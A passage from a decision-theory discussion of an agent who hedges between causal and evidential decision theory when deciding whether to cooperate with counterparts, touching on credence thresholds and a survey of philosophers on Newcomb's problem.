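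She also behaves differently from someone who believes EDT. With one counterpart and the usual shift of 0.5, an EDT agent cooperates but she refuses, because the weighted difference is 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. New arguments affect her differently too. If a good argument for CDT cut her credence in EDT from 10% to 2%, she would still cooperate with her 100 counterparts, but she would stop if another cut it to 0.5%.

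Her counterparts don't have to believe EDT either. If most people who favour CDT would cooperate once they accepted the wager, her choice could be evidence about many more agents than the minority who take one box in Newcomb's problem. But those agents would also have to accept hedging and compare the stakes in a similar way. The survey of philosophers recorded only which answer they favoured, so it doesn't show how many would.
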